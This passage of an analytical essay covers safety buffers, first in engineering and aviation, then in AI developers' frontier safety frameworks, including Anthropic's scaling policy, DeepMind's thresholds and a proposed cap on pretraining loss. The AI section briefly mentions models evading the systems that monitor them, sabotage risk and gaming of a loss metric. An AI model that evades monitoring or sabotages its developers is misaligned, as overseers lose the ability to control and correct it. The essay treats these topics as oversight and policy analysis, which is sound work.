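NASA's officials, the bridge designers and the FAA all treated the absence of a disaster as if it measured their distance from one. It sets only a loose limit on the risk. If every trial has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

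(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and the earlier bounds for collisions in Australian airspace and for small reactors follow from it.

Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The 24 earlier successes were consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12.5%, using the approximation 3/24, or 11.7% by exact calculation. Feynman found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. To support its figure from the flight record alone, management would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. The record was therefore only 1.27 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'.

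Washington's record was much longer, with 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings over the 39 months in the first row of the table. By the rule of three, 39 months without a collision would still be consistent with a rate of nearly one collision a year.

Near misses are much more informative. Suppose two aircraft collide if they pass within 75 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. If the 85 closest passes were spread evenly over distances of up to 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, each would have had a 1 in 200 chance of being a collision, which works out to about one collision every eight years. The estimate is rough and doesn't account for pilots steering apart when they see each other, but the FAA could have made it before the accident.

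The rule of three also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, which isn't true when people respond to success by cutting the margin. For simplicity, suppose each bridge depends on a single structural member of the kind described earlier, with coefficients of variation of 0.13 for strength and 0.20 for load. Designers reduce the ratio of mean strength to mean load after every ten successful bridges.

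| Mean strength / mean load | Chance that one bridge fails | Chance that all ten stand |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.0002% | over 99.99% |
| 2.5 | 0.006% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 63% |

The designers have a 98% chance of reaching the last row with 30 successes and no failures. None of those 30 bridges had a ratio of 1.5, so the 10% upper limit that the rule of three gives for their failure rate does not directly apply to that ratio. The next ten bridges have a 37% chance of including at least one collapse.

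### When experience does justify a smaller buffer

A record of success supports a smaller safety buffer only if the record would probably have looked different had the smaller buffer been unsafe. The Shuttle's 24 successes were likely even at a failure rate of 1 in 100, so they did not support a smaller buffer. When the vertical distance between aircraft was halved, radar would have shown too many aircraft far from their assigned heights long before any of them collided, so the evidence did support the change as far as errors in keeping height were concerned.

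Experience made the Shuttle's main engines safer, because engineers found faults and fixed them. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. If the fixes had done nothing, the chance of three or fewer falling in the second half would have been only about 1%. Feynman still allowed for one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission.

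Even a crack can be acceptable with the right evidence. Feynman mentions that the FAA was considering whether to count the time a crack takes to grow into a fracture as part of a blade's safety margin. It would count this time only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and for thoroughly tested materials. NASA's engines met none of these conditions.

For very rare disasters, no practical record of the whole system can pass the test. Rasmussen explains that operators must instead check each defence separately. In the plant with four defences, showing directly that all of them together miss no more than 1 event in 100 million would take 300 million clean trials, while showing that each misses no more than 1 in 100 takes 300 clean trials per defence, or 1,200 in all. Like Brooker's similar approach to collision risk, this works only if the parts are independent,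 but pressure on a whole organisation can weaken all its defences at once.

The test also cannot cover a type of failure nobody has thought of. Moisseiff could have repeatedly tested the bridge's strength against a steady wind without learning anything about twisting. Unexplained behaviour is often the only warning that the test has missed something, so nobody should reduce the buffer further until the behaviour is understood, even if it has done no harm.

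Rasmussen doubted that simply widening a margin would help, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The NTSB's proposed database would help make the boundary visible in aviation, since controllers and pilots could see close passes becoming more common without waiting for a collision.

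## Buffers in AI developers' safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The framework included a safety buffer of a stated size. A year later the company admitted that it could not confidently predict the buffer's size, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause that had made the buffer binding. Developers have since begun to debate another numerical limit, a cap on how well a model may predict text.

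### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to secure such a model against theft before training it, to add protections against misuse before releasing it, and to pause if these safeguards were not ready.

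The hard part was stopping in time, because good tests of a model's abilities are slow and may need extra training of their own, and the model can keep improving while staff run them. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it was worried about. It planned to repeat them whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute.

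Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute because the buffer had to be larger than the fourfold increase between tests. Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the limit is at 6. A model tested at 0.99 units doesn't trigger them, and the next test comes at 3.96 units, almost four times the trigger level. The model can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the limit, which leaves staff some room to finish testing. With a threefold buffer, the model would have passed the limit before the next test.

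On a logarithmic scale, this is the r × t term of the general formula. The whole buffer is ln 6 = 1.79, and the interval between tests uses ln 4 = 1.39 of it. The remaining 0.41 has to cover both the time the tests take and any error about where the limit is. Even if the tests took no time, keeping the chance of crossing the limit to 5% would require a σ of no more than 0.41/1.645 = 0.25, which is an error of about 28%. Anthropic could not estimate the limit nearly that precisely. It wrote in the same policy that nobody knew how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk.

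The company chose a sixfold buffer because it is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, but its evaluation protocol doesn't explain why it chose four. The company suggested testing at every twofold rise for more dangerous levels. With the same sixfold buffer, the model could then grow by a factor of three during testing instead of 1.5, and the buffer could absorb an error of nearly a factor of two.

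Anthropic also wrote that, if everything went to plan, it would train models that "just barely pass" the test for the next level and then pause. Using all the room a buffer allows is legitimate, just as people may fill a lift to its rated load. But the model is then likely to be near the trigger when the company has to decide what to do, so an error in placing the trigger matters every time.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and investigate. If they concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write a new one and resume training. If the model was close to the limit, they would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If it was already past the limit, they would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them. Replacing the test could be a proper recalibration,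 but the company would be judging its own test while wanting to resume training.

### How long the buffer lasts

A buffer measured in effective compute runs out sooner when progress is faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln g years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between fourfold tests | Time left for testing | Whole sixfold buffer |
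|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15.1 months | 4.4 months | 19.6 months |
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 2.1 months | 9.3 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 1.1 months | 4.7 months |
| 1,000 times | 2.4 months | 0.7 months | 3.1 months |

At tenfold growth, Anthropic would have about two months to run its tests and decide what to do. At hundredfold growth it would have about one month, even though the buffer would still be a factor of six. Growth within a single training run can be faster still. A 90-day run at constant speed does a sixth of its computation in the first 15 days, so the total grows sixfold over the next 75.

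Counting only raw computing power would hide much of this growth. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This was far less than outsiders had assumed, because much of the models' improvement came from better methods.

Anthropic applied the 6x buffer loosely in its policy's first year. In its October 2024 review of that year, published on the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not predict the buffer's size with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that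 it might need quantitative predictions in future.

The review also found that staff had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions matter because the formula for a buffer assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, but a test that fails to draw out an ability can only make a model look weaker than it is.

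Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Better tests reduce σ, while a longer interval increases r × t. The change could have been worthwhile overall, but Anthropic gave no figures for either effect.

### Google DeepMind's lines and the human-expert yardstick

Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its early-warning tests have an "alert threshold" below each critical level, meant to catch models that might reach that level before the next round of tests. Like Anthropic in 2023, DeepMind is allowing for how much a model could improve between tests. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

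In April 2026 DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that DeepMind later updated, says these levels are meant to help the company spot and assess less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level may give useful warning that a model is becoming dangerous, but it marks a smaller harm, not a measured distance from a larger one. The post gives no number for the gap between a tracked level and a critical one, or for any of the alert thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether a model could cross the buffer between one test and the next.

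A developer could instead set the trigger a fixed margin below the performance of human experts, which has the advantage of being measurable. Anthropic's early test for autonomy partly took this approach. It used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and a model that succeeded at half of them would set off the trigger.

Part of such a margin can come from statistics. Suppose experts score 60% on a 200-question test. The score of an equally able model would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. To keep the chance of missing a model at expert level to 5%, the developer should act at a score of about 54%. But if longer reasoning would raise the model's score by 10 points, a model that scores 54% can already outperform the experts. The statistical part of the margin is easy to calculate, but it is probably smaller than the part needed to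 cover such gains.

### What happened when models reached the line

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, although it wasn't sure that they had passed the level 3 threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material useful for chemical or biological weapons.

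The uncertainty remained when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended. If a study takes six months and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the newest models at the end have about three times as much as the model studied.

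Anthropic's precaution in May 2025 is the best evidence that a buffer of this kind can work. The company adopted safeguards before it had proof that they were needed, and found that it could afford them and make them work. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out the "Critical" level.

Acting early is much harder when the response is a heavy burden. By the rule given earlier, a developer should act once the chance of having passed the limit exceeds B/(B + H). If its own share of the harm would be 100 units and the burden of using classifiers is 1 unit, it should switch them on at a chance of about 1%. If the burden of a pause is 50 units, it will not pause until the chance reaches about 33%. Evidence as unclear as the biology results might support either figure, so the developer can reasonably install classifiers and, from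 its own point of view, also reasonably refuse to pause.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research led to a similar difficulty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This document would set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a substitute, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

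Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold with the next one up, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing competitors, politics and the limits of what one company could manage alone. It did not present new evidence that automating entry-level research was less dangerous than it had thought. Aviation regulators had years of radar measurements to support them when they halved the vertical distance between aircraft. Anthropic's change was closer to erosion, although the sabotage report gave outsiders some of the analysis that an affirmative case would have provided.

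### The dropped pause commitment

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also removed the language by which Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model whose risks it could not keep acceptable. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The zone of ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and AI safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
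- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic kept some commitments for itself, including the level 3 protections, and reclassified the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It rejected the alternative of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, because it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report.

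These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A country that cuts its own mackerel catch while its neighbours keep fishing is in the same position. The argument is reasonable, but it departs from the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic refused to count other companies' models when it judged how much risk its own models added. Anthropic feared a "race to the bottom" and wrote that the danger from others' models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

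Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, disliked the change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. Their assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, sets out three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have put it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause to avoid pausing. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which they consider the best option.

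The escape clause had broadened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had therefore never thought a pause very likely. They report that others read the promise as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some have lost trust in its commitments as a result.

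They also describe an incentive that would affect any developer with a similar policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Failing to declare it could have misled outsiders about the risk. A threshold offers less protection than its wording suggests if developers don't admit to reaching it, just as a reporting system does if controllers don't report their mistakes.

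One way to get honest declarations is to remove the penalty, and another is to have somebody else make them. Under version 3, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund call this grading one's own homework. They say that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

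The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in less than five months, the latest being version 3.4 of 8 July 2026. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. Others changed the thresholds, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The company publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so readers can see what changed.

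Then, in November 2026, Anthropic held back without having promised to. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). According to Faisal, it also delayed starting to train its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report from earlier that month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Some critics were not reassured. The same article reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had condemned the company for racing to build AI that can build itself.

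These pauses suggest that Anthropic was still willing to stop after dropping the commitment. Version 3.1 had already said that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But because such pauses are at the company's discretion, competitors and regulators cannot tell how dangerous the next model would have to be for Anthropic to pause again.

### A cap on pretraining loss

The newest proposal would replace judgements about dangerous abilities with a single measurement. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

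loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%. Anthropic used the same kind of measurement in 2023 to track effective compute, so the idea of pacing AI by its loss predates the current debate.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a first limit based on loss (a measure of a model's prediction error) and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that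 other methods mainly harness it. Tracking loss would therefore help people anticipate new abilities before anyone has written tests for them. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

Pachocki's range comes from extending a recent trend. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.70, so the number is useful mainly as a point for developers to stop together and assess the risks. They may have little time to do so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about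 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take 11 months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, set out broader principles on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), they want developers to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits. But loss does not directly measure how a model compares with people, so developers would need other tests to translate a figure such as 0.70 into how far a model exceeds human ability.

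Loss has advantages over earlier measures. It is a continuous number, so developers can see it approaching a cap. It also reflects better training methods, which a cap on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most important being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The comparison below uses the losses OpenAI published and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The figures are from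 Faisal.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. This is a serious flaw in a safety limit, which is meant to guarantee that a model is no more capable than a certain level.

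Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its real ability. Several commentators give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, but it could still be brilliant at everything else. Subtler versions would be harder to catch, just as laboratory tests didn't detect Volkswagen's software.

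Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people want. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The cap could therefore slow progress but make each unit of it more dangerous.

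Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. An independent body could fix this fairly easily by keeping a common set of texts and measuring loss per character instead.

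### How much a cap would slow AI down

The first objection is partly a question of size, which Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. The coefficient on release date shows how fast models improve when loss stays the same.

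At a fixed loss, models improved by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The kind of text used to measure loss made little difference. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. A buffer of 10 points below some dangerous score would then last about 17 months instead of nine. Models would still use up the buffer, just as a fleet that keeps to its permitted fishing days can still catch more by buying better sonar.

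Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap leaves out. In the comparison of OpenAI's models, the gain of 22 points at constant loss took the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, a rate of about 24 points a year. Developers were then applying reinforcement learning on a large scale for the first time and may not be able to repeat such a jump. The two estimates also use different versions of the index. Even so, the true rate under a cap could be well above 6.9 points a year.

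In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They also worry about an "overhang", progress that builds up unused while a cap is in place. If methods become ten times more efficient during a year-long cap, a developer could increase its effective compute tenfold at once by breaking the cap or when it is lifted, more than Anthropic's sixfold buffer from 2023. Someone who stole the unused methods could do the same.

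Larsen and colleagues support the cap anyway, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect that auditors would notice flagrant gaming, and that developers could improve a flawed standard more easily than they could create one from scratch. They would also like to restrict research on better pretraining methods, so that less overhang builds up. Supporting the cap seems right, because even halving the pace is worthwhile if developers spend the extra time on monitoring. The cap would become harmful mainly if governments treated it as sufficient.

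Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance. Several measures are harder to evade than one, but each would need a threshold, which raises the same question about where the numbers come from.

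Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a buffer measured in time. Faisal describes it as a set number of days after training during which a company would not use a frontier-advancing model for its own AI research. A sixfold buffer shrinks from nine months to under five when yearly growth rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, but a 60-day wait stays the same length. The weakness is that tests don't get shorter as growth speeds up, and Anthropic's laboratory trial was still inconclusive by the time more powerful models arrived.

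## When the limit is vague rather than unknown

People measure a buffer from a limit, so a vague limit gives them no definite point to measure from. Many of the harms that AI developers want to prevent are vague, such as a model giving novices "meaningful" help with a weapon or an agent going too far into somebody else's computer. A developer can still set a sharp trigger as long as some cases are clearly safe. This is harder for boundary constraints on agents, because there is no agreed way to measure how close an action is to crossing the boundary.

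### The crowded lift

Two passengers don't crowd the lift whose plate forbids crowding, and adding one more never seems to turn an uncrowded lift into a crowded one. Repeating that step 18 times leads to the false conclusion that twenty passengers don't crowd it either. This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. It is traditionally credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains of sand make a heap.

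Sorting the cases into three groups doesn't remove the vagueness, because the borderline group has no sharp edge. Up to five passengers might be clearly fine, six to ten borderline, and eleven or more clearly crowded. But people who agree that eight is borderline can still disagree about whether five is clearly fine or slightly doubtful, and no measurement would settle that either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the borderline region has borderline cases of its own.

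Vagueness threatens the idea of a buffer. If the boundary of a "crowded" lift is vague, a cautious engineer will measure the buffer from where doubtful cases begin. That point is vague too, so the engineer needs a second buffer to avoid the doubtful cases, then a third to avoid cases that might be doubtful. If this continues without end, nobody can ever use the lift.

### Why the regress stops

The regress depends on the assumption that people must locate an edge before they can keep away from it. The best reply avoids that assumption:

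1. People write the trigger themselves, so it can be sharp even if the limit is not. "No more than four passengers" is easy to check.
2. A trigger does its job if every case it allows is clearly safe. It doesn't have to mark the place where clearly safe cases end.
3. Some cases are clearly safe. Nobody who understands the word thinks that two people crowd this lift.
4. Somebody can therefore pick a number well inside the clearly safe cases without knowing where they end.

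The drawback of this reply is that whoever limited the lift to four passengers can't say how wide the buffer is or how likely a lift with four people is to be crowded, whereas bridge engineers can state a reliability index for their buffer.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some cases are clearly safe, and for AI that claim can be false. A developer in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity" is already using models that it can't clearly classify as safe. To set a trigger among the clearly safe cases, it would have to give up models it already has.

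The general formula would work again for OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices if the company decided that helping 1% of novices counts as meaningful. L would then be 1%. In a trial with 1,000 novices, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. For a 5% tolerated chance, the trigger is 1% − 1.645 × 0.31%, or about 0.48%, so OpenAI should act if the model helped five or more of them.

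But 1% may not be clearly safe. If a million people tried, 10,000 would succeed. A trial of 1,000 people would be too small to show that the rate is below 0.1%, even if the model helped nobody, because by the rule of three that takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Setting a low limit removes the vagueness, but it is expensive to measure whether a model stays below it.

### Williamson's margin for error

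The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that words like "crowded" have sharp limits that nobody can know. On this view, there is a largest number of passengers the lift can hold without being crowded. The way people use the word determines that number, but in a way too complex for anyone to trace, and slightly different usage could have made it higher or lower.

Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin-for-error principle. When people can't reliably tell similar cases apart, they know that something is true of one case only if it is also true of the cases close to it. Suppose the hidden limit is eight passengers. Someone who believes that a lift with eight passengers is uncrowded is right, but only by luck, because they would have believed the same if the limit had been seven. If the margin is one passenger, people can know that a lift is uncrowded only when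 it holds seven passengers or fewer.

The principle also shows how large a margin the regress would require. Knowing that you know the lift is uncrowded requires another margin, so it is possible only with six passengers or fewer. Each further layer of knowledge lowers that maximum by one. Limiting the lift to four passengers allows four layers, and even an empty lift allows only eight. No limit could provide endless layers, which is a good reason not to demand them. In practice, engineers already stop early. The US standard for reactor instruments, for example, adds only one allowance for uncertainty about the error itself.

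Many philosophers deny that vague words have hidden limits. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's work in the 1970s, hold that usage leaves several acceptable ways to make a word precise. "Crowded" might begin at seven, eight, nine or ten passengers. A statement is true if it is true under every one of these precise meanings, so it is true that four people don't crowd the lift, but there is no fact of the matter about whether eight people do.

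The chance of having crossed a limit means something different on each view. Williamson can say that a lift with eight passengers has, for example, an even chance of being crowded, and an operator could put that figure into the formula p > B/(B + H). For a supervaluationist, there is no hidden fact for the 50% to describe. Usage has left the question open, and somebody has to decide it. Both views allow a trigger of four passengers, so a developer that chooses a trigger among clear cases doesn't need to settle the dispute, but one working among borderline cases needs to say whether its probabilities describe a hidden fact or its own indecision.

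### Arbitrary lines and small steps

Critics of such a trigger can reasonably ask why it is four and not five. The US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a good answer in a 1928 dissent. He wrote that any exact point between night and day, or between childhood and maturity, looks arbitrary by itself. But when a line is necessary and logic can't determine exactly where it belongs, he argued, people should accept the legislature's choice unless it is far outside any reasonable range. Fisheries scientists do something similar when they set Blim by convention for stocks whose data show no bend.

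Someone who accepts the line but asks to move it slightly is harder to answer. If four passengers are clearly fine, five will look fine too, and next year so will six. This is the sorites argument again, but now each small step changes the rule itself. A developer that set its threshold at 1% of novices and raised it by a tenth of its current value at each revision would be above 10% after 25 revisions.

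The claim that no single step makes a difference is false on both views of vagueness. Williamson holds that one particular step crosses the limit and that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists hold that every acceptable way of making the word precise puts the crossing at some step, but not always the same one. Other philosophers allow truth to come in degrees. On their view, the claim that a given step makes no difference is nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up over many steps. If the claim falls 0.05 short of full truth for each of the 18 steps from two passengers to twenty, the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 0.1 true.

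Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) shows that sensible choices can take someone to the end of such a series. Quinn imagines a person wearing a device that delivers electric current at 1,000 settings, so close together that no one can feel the difference between one and the next. Each week the person may move up one setting for $10,000 but can never move down. Every step looks worth taking, yet at the top the person is in agony and would gladly give back all the money. Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

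An organisation can apply this by making anyone who wants to move a trigger justify the total change from the original. If the original limit was four passengers and the current one is six, someone who wants seven must justify going from four to seven. The helicopter and airline crews near Washington had no such comparison, because the separation they had drifted away from was no longer part of their daily practice.

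### What a bright line wrongly forbids

Lawyers call a trigger of this kind a bright-line rule and contrast it with a standard such as "drive carefully". Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the work each involves. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to decide in advance what it covers, but less work each time a person has to follow it or a court has to apply it. Rules therefore take less work overall where similar cases come up often. This favours bright lines for AI agents, since nobody could make a considered judgement about each of the billions of runs a large developer carries out.

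Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) stresses that any such rule will also cover cases that its purpose doesn't. If five people would be comfortable in the lift, a limit of four means one of them has to wait unnecessarily. Moving 1,200 people each morning would take 300 full trips instead of 240.

A bright line can even cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In 1927 Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who can't be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later the Court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver who couldn't see past parked railway cars. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the truck. The Court limited Holmes's rule and returned to asking what a reasonable driver would do.

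Writing exceptions into the rule reduces these errors but brings back the vagueness. "Four passengers, unless more would clearly be comfortable" again leaves people to judge what counts as crowded. It is usually better to let a named person approve exceptions one at a time, which keeps the limit clear for everyone else and leaves a record of how often people ask to exceed it.

### Boundaries as information flow

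A boundary constraint on an AI agent would be easier to buffer if the size of a crossing could be measured. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposed a definition that would allow this. Critch (2023) defines a boundary more briefly as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of an abstract space such as cyberspace. Examples include a person's skin, a garden fence, a national border and a firewall.

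The formal version divides the world into an interior V (Critch says "viscera"), an environment E, and a boundary with two parts. The outside world mainly controls the passive part, P, and the interior mainly controls the active part, A. For a government statistics service, V would be its internal programs and files, P the requests that arrive, A the reports it sends out, and E everyone else. Two quantities describe leaks:

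infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The primes mark the next moment in time. I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information about X that someone who already knows Z gains by learning Y. Infiltration is zero if an observer who knows the current state of the interior and the boundary couldn't predict the interior's next state any better by also knowing about the outside world. If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect.

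A tolerance would be a maximum number of bits. A developer could put the limit at 20 bits, for example, and the trigger at 10. Critch hopes that norms based on such quantities could win wide agreement because they don't depend on anyone's particular preferences. As a safety limit, though, a tolerance in bits has serious problems:

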